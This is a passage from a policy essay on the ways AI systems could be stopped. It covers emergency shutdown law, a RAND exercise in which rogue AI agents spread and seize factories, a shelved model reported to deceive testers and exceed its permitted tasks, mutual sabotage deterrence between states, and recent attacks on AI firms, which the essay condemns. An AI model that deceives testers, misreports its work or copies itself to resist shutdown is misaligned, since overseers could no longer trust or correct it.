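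*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that companies mostly haven't agreed on the best warning signs, and that there is no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mainly on tests before release and on the developer's own monitoring. Outsiders do few checks, and a model may behave differently when tested. The study recommends written rules for raising the alarm, regular drills, and protection for employees who report problems.

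The Kill Switch Act would set some thresholds for an order, but the threshold of ten deaths or $100 million of damage can be met only after the harm has happened. Its other triggers, such as an AI concealing its actions, could justify an order earlier if someone detected the concealment.

### Not knowing what caused the harm

Officials who notice an attack may still not know that an AI is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND used to explore this problem. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each group of 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

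In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun to take over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

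The players' choices in the first half depended heavily on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess could rule out the response it needed.

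The players favoured steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But they judged the government poorly equipped to shut systems down. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines.

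The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because its designers chose the scenario and deliberately leaned towards a loss of control. Four runs with small changes between them are also weak evidence of what a real government would do. The players' difficulty seems realistic, though. Several kinds of attacker could cause the same damage, and a government that suspected a foreign state would have little reason to start by ordering an American company to turn off its model.

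Doubt would also help a human controller. A company or government accused of using its AI to attack someone could blame hackers, a rival state or a malfunction, and keep the system running during the investigation.

### What a shutdown costs

A company that withdraws its main model loses income immediately, while the harm it prevents may be uncertain and may fall on other people. Its customers lose access too, and in the June shutdown they had no warning or transition period, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute. The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from attackers, but it also took the models away from people using them to defend computer systems. Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable.

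This was a fairly mild case, since Anthropic's older models stayed available and everyone could use a competitor's. The harm would be greater if institutions no longer had staff who could do the work by hand. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who expects that suddenly losing a model could disrupt many businesses overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, thinks smaller companies would suffer most because they have less money to spread across several models.

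People who rely on a system for their job, medical care or companionship also have a reason to oppose a shutdown, even if they agree that the system carries some risk. The disagreement would probably be worst when the evidence of danger was ambiguous, which is also when an early shutdown could do the most good.

An AI system can become hard to switch off even if it isn't hostile. Companies want their products to grow quickly, to survive equipment failures and to become indispensable to customers, and each of these makes a later shutdown harder. A government may protect the system as a military asset. Besides hiding and copying itself, a rogue AI might find people and weapons to defend it. Resisting shutdown would be easier if its owners had already made it fast-growing, widely duplicated and hard to do without.

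The Kill Switch Act has officials consider backup arrangements, such as moving customers to an earlier version of the model, to reduce the disruption from a shutdown. Rasser's proposal also includes options between doing nothing and shutting everything down. A new agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and could then impose a temporary remedy, such as a patch, closer monitoring or access for fewer users. It would have to give a written decision within 30 days. Less disruptive options make it more likely that someone will act early, but they wouldn't help much against an AI that had already got around its operator's controls.

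### Withholding a model and withdrawing one

Developers sometimes give up revenue for safety. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

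OpenAI gave up a launch the day before its annual developer conference, which is evidence against the view that companies will always put revenue first. It had already responded to the September 20 incident by halting training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. That halt is closer to switching off a running system than a delayed release is, and the company presumably lost research time because of it.

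But nobody outside OpenAI depended on GPT-6.1 Astra yet, so no customer lost a service, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models while it worked on a better one. The wait was also short, as Epoch AI was already comparing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its rivals by mid-November. A company that withdraws a deployed model has to take it away from paying customers, and perhaps admit that it should never have released it.

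GPT-6 Astra is a harder case for OpenAI because it has already been released. On September 3 the company announced that the model had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit new weaknesses in secure systems without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Reports of the shelved release mention no plan to withdraw GPT-6 Astra. Keeping it available may have been reasonable, since a company can add safeguards around a capable model, but it shows that worrying test results don't automatically lead to a withdrawal.

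The June dispute is the best recent test of whether a company will withdraw a popular model when asked. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable 5 or take the model down, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the reported technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a problem it considered narrow.

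Anthropic may have been right about the risk, in which case its refusal doesn't show that it would refuse in a real emergency. But a company in a real emergency might also believe at first that the problem was narrow. The case suggests that outsiders should expect a developer to contest the evidence before withdrawing a deployed model, and an order to work faster than a request. OpenAI's shelving of an unreleased model does little to change these expectations.

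### Who should control a model the military uses

Anthropic was already disputing military uses of Claude with the Pentagon when the June letter arrived. After the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. The government thus put pressure on Anthropic through its customers, without interfering with the models.

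This history made the June shutdown look suspicious to some observers. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the shutdown was retaliation, but it does show the danger of giving officials a shutdown power with vague standards. They could use it against a company whose policies they dislike and leave a more dangerous system running elsewhere.

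The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

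The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). An army's worry about this is understandable, because a supplier with that ability could change or withdraw a model during a war. But the same ability let Anthropic obey the Commerce Department's order within hours. The Pentagon could remove the worry by insisting on its own copy of a model's weights and running the model on its own machines. The developer would then have no technical way to stop a military use it objected to.

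## What a rival state could do to a concentrated AI project

A government that holds its own copy of a model doesn't need the developer's consent to use it, and its courts may not want to interfere. Another government might still be able to stop that government. Powerful states have spies, hackers and missiles, and would have a reason to use them if they expected a rival's AI to leave them defenceless.

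*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that states will hold back because they expect this. The paper calls this theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

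The theory is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. The sabotage would keep a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would be less effective against a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### Why a state might fear a rival's AI

A country that alone had superintelligence could, on this view, develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and perhaps find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promise to use the system peacefully. They would also be in danger if the country lost control of the system, so they have a reason to act whether or not they expect it to keep control.

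The fear makes most sense if a small lead can grow very quickly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says this could happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A country that started one a few months before its rivals might end up far ahead of them.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the gap would grow so large. They point out that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. They also expect well-protected nuclear weapons to survive an AI-assisted first strike. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning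 AI that roughly matches people across most tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that no state can base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about recursion. Many military planners probably think this way, but it isn't clear that political leaders would agree. In Two Moonshots, another of RAND's exercises, Smith and colleagues found that players' beliefs about the advantage of reaching AGI first affected how seriously they considered moves that could destabilise relations with China. Real leaders would probably disagree in the same way, and MAIM depends on what they believe.

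Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps that a state could take if a rival's AI project frightened it enough: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. The state would start with the milder steps and give its rival a chance to back down before each further one.

They think the threat is credible because frontier AI is concentrated. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips in very large data centres, which are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. A single national compound would be especially exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An owner could fix some of these weaknesses, but would fall behind in the race while doing it.

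The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM it strikes first to keep a rival from finishing its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say the sabotage could work even if nobody found out who did it.

### Can rivals see how far a project has got?

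To act in time, a state has to know how far its rival has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that it would know this.

A better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware, so spies who watch only chips, data centres and total compute could misjudge a rival's progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too short for a government to confirm and respond to. The work takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites, so an intelligence service has many places to watch. Spying can also cause trouble itself, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its secrets too.

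Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistook this for a race to superintelligence, it might attack needlessly. If it missed a breakthrough, it might not attack until it was too late. Each side would also know that the other was guessing, and might strike early for fear that the other would.

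Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think a recursion would probably take months or years, long enough to notice, and that states could agree on inspections and on ways to verify where chips are.

The first part of this reply doesn't answer Arnold. Even if every race has the same problem, a threat to sabotage a project at the right moment works only if someone can recognise that moment. The second part is better, at least for large projects, since a spy agency can presumably learn more about a big data centre than Epoch AI does. But a picture of the building doesn't show what the chips inside are computing, which a state would need to know before it risked a war.

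### Where to draw the line

Even with perfect information, a state would still have to decide how much progress is too much. David Abecassis addresses this problem in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to take the forbidden step without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and both must clearly understand where it is.

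Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as one such line. Abecassis objects that a state would then be reacting at the last possible moment. The line is also blurry. AI tools speed up research gradually, so a country could keep taking small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack on its own. A model trained to write ordinary software may also be good at AI research, and its developer can improve it further after training.

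Inspections would make the line easier to monitor, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs a credible threat to get the inspections, but without inspections it doesn't know when to carry out the threat. It might have to threaten something else its rival values, which would mean a much broader conflict.

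Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid that way. States can also tell each other what worries them. If that fails, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

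This seems partly right, since vague threats do sometimes restrain people. But everyone would notice if the American grid failed, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory had automated most of its research. Each might then see the other's small act of sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, because outsiders could monitor both more easily. This would have a major drawback, since the same data centres train new models and serve ordinary customers, so countries would have to give up some of the benefits of AI to avoid crossing the line.

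### Could sabotage stop enough of the work?

The United States has many data centres, and China has its own. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND recalls an earlier critique he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, which concluded that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If they are right, the threat of such an attack isn't credible, because few leaders would start a nuclear war to slow down a research programme.

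The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to stop. Destroying a whole country's AI capacity would indeed mean attacking a very large number of sites, since even the five largest known sites hold only a small part of the world's compute. A single developer's compute is more concentrated, so interrupting one project would mean attacking far fewer sites than the critique implies. But the government behind the project could move the work to another company's chips, and the attacker might soon have to target the whole country's capacity anyway.

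Abecassis doubts that even successful sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch training closely and can go back to the last checkpoint. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects covertly, and both keep progressing more slowly.

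Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay would still be useful. A rival that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less alarming ways to develop AI. If it ignored every warning and fortified its laboratories, other states would at least know what it intended.

A delay of a few months could matter a great deal if two countries were close in the race or about to negotiate. It would matter less to someone who wanted nobody ever to build the system. Abecassis also asks why a country that expected superintelligence to make it permanently secure would give it up for fear of a delay. A country that expected to lose the race anyway might well give it up, but the country in the lead probably wouldn't.

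### Would the threat make war more likely?

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would commit both sides to starting a war under conditions that neither could define. They would watch each other with near paranoia, which could lead to what the earlier RAND critique called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that feared an attack might also rush to finish its project before one came.

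Sabotage could escalate in several ways. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be riskier still. Delaney observes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the United States seemingly couldn't tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or nuclear warhead, so its leaders would have to decide how to respond before they knew.

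Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for the danger. They argue that if superintelligence threatens a state's survival, rational states will consider attacking whether or not anyone has a theory about it, and that an agreed escalation ladder makes them less likely to begin with a missile strike. They also see sabotage as a form of self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression.

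The danger would probably exist without MAIM, but that doesn't mean announcing a policy of sabotage would reduce it. The announcement could make restraint more attractive, but it could also lead each side to mistake an ordinary power failure for the start of an attack.

The Chinese reaction to an August 2026 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, suggests how such talk sounds abroad. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes lists sabotage and cyberattacks among the options for a country that has fallen behind, with bombing as the last and most dangerous. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". Its commentary, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, treats the report as a sign of what Washington might do,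 although Stokes no longer works for the government. The newspaper's view may not be the Chinese leadership's, but the exchange doesn't look like a step towards the calm discussion of red lines that Hendrycks and Khoja want.

Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 are only weak evidence that a state would go this far, because Iran was already at war and the host countries had no nuclear weapons. China attacking the American mainland in peacetime would be a very different decision. Delaney thinks such an attack would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

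### How likely is it that mutual sabotage works?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tries to put a number on all this. The estimate takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and splits the argument into three premises:

1. China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%). This means either that the Communist Party would fall or that China would no longer be a great power.
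2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60%).
3. If both of these happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252) that the dynamic predicted by Hendrycks and colleagues will occur. Whether it would be a good thing is a separate question, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and how much safer a slower project would be.

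The same numbers also give the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | about 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | about 25% |

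The third outcome is the most worrying, because China would have attacked and the United States would be carrying on or fighting back. On these numbers it is about two-thirds as likely as the outcome MAIM's supporters hope for.

Delaney describes the second and third numbers as conditional, meaning that each assumes the earlier premises are true, but also calls the premises "largely independent". The calculation doesn't require independence. If the second and third numbers are conditional, multiplying all three gives the exact chance that all the premises hold, even if the premises are closely connected.

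Independence would matter if each number were a judgement about one premise by itself. The chance that all three held could then be anything from zero, if at least one failed in every case, to 60%, if the second and third always came true together and only when the first did.

The premises are connected, and the conditional numbers should reflect that. Delaney notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate strongly. If China became almost certain of retaliation, the second number might fall to 30%, and the total to about 13%. But China might act only when it had good reason to think the United States would give way. The third number should then be higher, and raising it to 80% would bring the total to about 34%.

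The 25% is also too low for what Delaney says it measures, which is the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. The second premise already includes a delay of that length, so that chance should be at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The premises also leave out the possibility that China's threats alone persuade the United States to slow down. In that case, deterrence would have worked without any attack, but Delaney's second premise would be false.

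One commenter on the essay put the three numbers at 90%, 95% and 70%, which gives about 60%. Most of the difference comes from counting lower-level sabotage, such as cyberattacks, which the commenter thinks China would very likely carry out. The commenter gave direct strikes only a 20% chance, and using that as the second number lowers the result to about 13%. Another commenter thought 70% was much too high for the first premise, because China's leaders could always tell themselves that their own companies were only slightly behind.

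None of these numbers comes from data, so the difference between 25% and 35% means little. They are more useful for showing where people disagree. Two people may agree about what China would do, but the one who thinks of MAIM as a quiet hacking campaign can consider it likely while the one who thinks of missiles considers it unlikely.

### How an owner can protect a data centre

An owner that fears an attack can make its AI harder to reach. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the very large data-centre campuses now under construction to become high-value targets in war, so protecting them is partly a matter for ordinary defence planning.

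Putting a data centre underground would protect it from some weapons. But chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and removing that heat from a very large site under a mountain would be difficult and expensive. Construction would probably also take years. Burying a small site that runs a few copies of a finished model would be much easier, so a government could protect a system it already had while its efforts to train a better one stayed exposed.

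The owner can also defend an existing site with air defences, guards and better computer security. This is quicker than building underground, but protecting every site this way is expensive, and a determined great power might still get through.

Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, recommend that data centres be geographically dispersed and that governments treat them as critical infrastructure. If an owner divides its chips among twenty distant sites, an attacker has to disable many of them to do the damage that one strike might have done to a single site. This works better for inference than for training, because chips have to exchange a lot of data during training. The owner also needs more staff and has more sites to defend.

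A more exotic option is to put the data centre in orbit, where it would run on sunlight and be out of reach for nearly everyone on the ground, including an angry crowd or a weaker hostile neighbour. The strongest states could still attack it. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test, and they can track satellites easily. An attack in orbit might also be easier for a leader to order than one on the ground, because it needn't kill anyone or touch another country's territory. The owner would have to launch every chip, radiate the heat into space and manage without easy repairs.

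Two strategies from RAND researchers would make this kind of protection official policy. Under Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Most importantly, they would prepare their societies to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents, and would hide, disperse, defend and harden parts of their AI infrastructure. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side wins, so a country that can withstand an attack has less reason to strike first.

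The other is Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to get through the transition to AGI without a disaster, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. They don't propose to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. An unsigned review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists hardening, spare capacity, dispersal and new government agencies among their measures. The reviewer doubts that these measures would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, and asks what use it would be to survive the transition if a rival's AI improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up.

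The RAND researchers and Hendrycks disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress. If progress is gradual, protected data centres should make both sides calmer, much as missile submarines did in the Cold War by ensuring that neither side could win with a surprise attack. If recursive self-improvement could give one country total dominance within months, its rivals would see a fortified data centre as preparation for dominance and might attack before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Delaney adds that someone who favours MAIM might want data centres in remote places, so that a rival could sabotage them with less loss of life.

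### What only states can do

If an AI went rogue, the host government might welcome, or at least tolerate, foreign help in attacking it. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted Chinese cooperation quickly. But the two governments would have to agree that the AI was out of control. If the host thought its system was working properly, or didn't want to admit a failure, it would probably treat foreign sabotage as an attack.

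A powerful state still has far more physical means of resisting an obedient AI than anyone else does. It can spy on a project for years, break into its computers, restrict its supply of chips and, as a last resort, bomb its buildings. Most governments have only some of these means, and a private group has hardly any. The quieter means are easier to use but mostly cause delay. The means most likely to stop a large project also carry the greatest risk of war, and if the project's owner has nuclear weapons, the war could do more harm than the AI the attacker was trying to stop.

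## What one person or a small group can do

One person almost certainly can't stop a large AI system by force. The few people who have attacked AI companies or data centres have not noticeably slowed them. But someone with the right job or the right evidence can sometimes do much more, legally. For example, the June 2026 order that took two of Anthropic's models offline everywhere reportedly began with a finding by Amazon's security researchers.

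### The attacks so far

Most opposition to AI is peaceful. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examines the exceptions. It defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and to advance a political aim by intimidating a wider public. Two attacks in April 2026 met that definition.

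On April 6, someone attacked the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. Neither was harmed, AP (2026) reported. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a data centre in his district despite opposition from constituents, according to Mirror Indy (2026). The city had approved the necessary rezoning five days earlier, so the attack came too late to affect that decision. Police had not announced an arrest by late October, according to *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), an article about McCabe's study in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

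Four days after the Indianapolis attack, a man set fire to a gate outside the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at the headquarters. He pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder and carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges.

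The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, his lawyer said, according to a July report by ABC7 San Francisco (*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports a second attack on Altman's home within days of the first, though it isn't clear that the second was related to AI. Neither attack reduced OpenAI's computing capacity, and the company kept releasing new models that year.

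About ten people vandalized Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, on the night of September 15, breaking windows and painting graffiti. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby and later released her without conditions, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* that vandals also damaged a nearby building belonging to an AI company. "Ransack" seems too strong for what the police described, and nobody reported damage to computers. Mila was also an odd target, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and is among the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI.

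FBI agents arrested a 28-year-old Texan in April 2021, before he could carry out an earlier plot to attack an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He pleaded guilty that June and received ten years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. His grievance was with the government rather than with AI, and he reportedly hoped to knock out about 70% of the internet.

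The only death was in a much older case. On August 24, 1970, four opponents of the Vietnam War bombed a building at the University of Wisconsin because it housed the Army Mathematics Research Center, which did work for the US military. They killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist working in a basement laboratory. His research had no connection to the center, and four other people were injured, according to the UW–Madison Department of Physics' *A somber remembrance marks the 50th anniversary of the Sterling Hall bombing*.

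The explosion severely damaged the physics department but "barely affected" the center, according to Physics Today's *FBI renew hunt for University of Wisconsin bombing suspect* (2010). Authorities had arrested three of the four bombers by 1977. Two received seven-year sentences, and the fourth remains at large, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society.

### Why an attack doesn't stop the system

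The 2021 plotter badly overestimated the effect of losing one site. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf recovered even from Iran's strikes. A lone actor would do far less damage than those strikes to an AI system that had chips and copies of its weights at other sites.

Harming a company's leader wouldn't stop its models. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and named an interim chief executive the same day. Altman returned within a week, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. Losing a leader permanently might change a company's strategy, but the company would still have its model weights, chips and nearly all of its staff, and its investors would still want a return.

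A secret project that kept its only copy of the weights at one site would be more fragile, but the public might not know it existed. Attacking people or buildings would be even less useful against a rogue AI that had copied itself elsewhere, and could injure the staff trying to shut the system down.

Small attacks do some damage. McCabe's study counts more than 240 AI-equipped licence-plate cameras destroyed across the United States by early September 2026. Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) mentions burned driverless taxis and says companies now have to budget for security, repairs and bad publicity. If enough people did this, a company might withdraw its cameras or cars from a city, but it would still have its AI models, which run elsewhere.

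Attacks also harm peaceful critics. After the attack on his home, Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* might have played a part, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). He also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". But an attack makes it easier for a company to treat hostile journalism as a security problem, and critics then have to spend time explaining that they oppose violence.

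Attacking people over AI would also be wrong even if it worked. The April attacks endangered a sleeping child and office guards, who had no say over whether anyone built an AI system or a data centre. Someone who sincerely expects AI to cause human extinction might answer that killing one person is justified if it saves billions. But the attacker would have to be right that the catastrophe is coming, that this attack would prevent it, and that nothing peaceful could. Nothing in the record supports the claim that an attack would prevent the catastrophe. And if one person's forecast were enough to justify killing, the same reasoning would justify an attack by someone convinced that slowing AI down would cause millions of deaths.

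### Does terrorism achieve political aims?

An attacker might hope to frighten a company or government into giving up the system, without expecting to damage it. To test whether this strategy works, the political scientist Max Abrahms listed the political objectives of all 28 organisations that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist groups since 2001, and checked which objectives the groups had achieved (*Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, 2006).

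Abrahms found that the groups achieved only three of their 42 objectives, or 7%. All three successes belonged to organizations that were more like small armies than a few people with a grievance. Two were by Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, which drove international peacekeepers and later Israeli forces out of Lebanon, according to Middle East Forum's *Does terrorism work, meaning, does it achieve its perpetrators' objectives?* The third was by the Tamil Tigers, who controlled part of Sri Lanka until the army defeated them in 2009.

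Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed, whatever their goals. Abrahms thinks this is because people judge attackers' aims by the harm the attacks do. If a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society and that concessions are pointless. In a later article, *El terrorismo es eficaz en la teoría, pero no en la práctica*, Abrahms writes that governments facing terrorism seldom make strategic concessions and generally go on the offensive.

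The 7% is an imperfect measure of how well terrorism works. The State Department's list leaves out groups that had already won and stopped fighting, such as Algeria's National Liberation Front, which used terrorism in the war that ended French rule in 1962. Many groups on the list also had very ambitious goals, such as ending a state, and might have failed just as often by peaceful means. Weak groups may turn to terrorism because they are already losing, in which case the violence isn't the whole reason they fail. The finding about targets has the same problem, since a group strong enough to fight an army may be more likely to win anyway.

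Other critics think Abrahms measures the wrong thing. The political scientist Peter Krause argues that a group can use violence to become stronger than its rivals even when their shared cause makes no progress. Abrahms accepts that whether terrorism works depends on the definition of success. In an interview with E-International Relations, he said that if success means causing damage, fear and media attention, terrorism succeeds every time.

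Given these criticisms, it is unclear how often a large, durable organisation can win this way, but there is little reason to think a lone actor could. Most groups in the sample had members, money and years to apply pressure. One person can frighten an executive for a few weeks but can't credibly promise that the attacks will stop if the company gives in, because the next attacker may be a stranger with different demands.

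A lone attacker might hope that others will follow, and prosecutors say the man accused of attacking Altman's home carried a document urging others to do the same. McCabe found no organisation behind the April attacks and no sign that the attackers had inspired one another. He warns that this could change if more people came to believe that protests and elections can't affect AI, and gives the example of the African National Congress, which formed an armed wing in 1961 after South Africa's government banned it.

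### What violence does to a movement's support

Researchers have studied riots and protests more closely than attacks by individuals. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. To isolate the effect of violence, Wasow compared places with more and less rain in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. Rain keeps people off the streets but shouldn't otherwise change how they vote months later. Wasow estimated that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

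Violence doesn't always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019) that local voters became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. People near a riot may see it as a sign of real hardship, while people further away see a threat to order. An attack on a family home seems much more likely to be seen as a threat, especially if few people share the attacker's grievance. But no comparable study of the April attacks exists, so their effect on public opinion is unknown.

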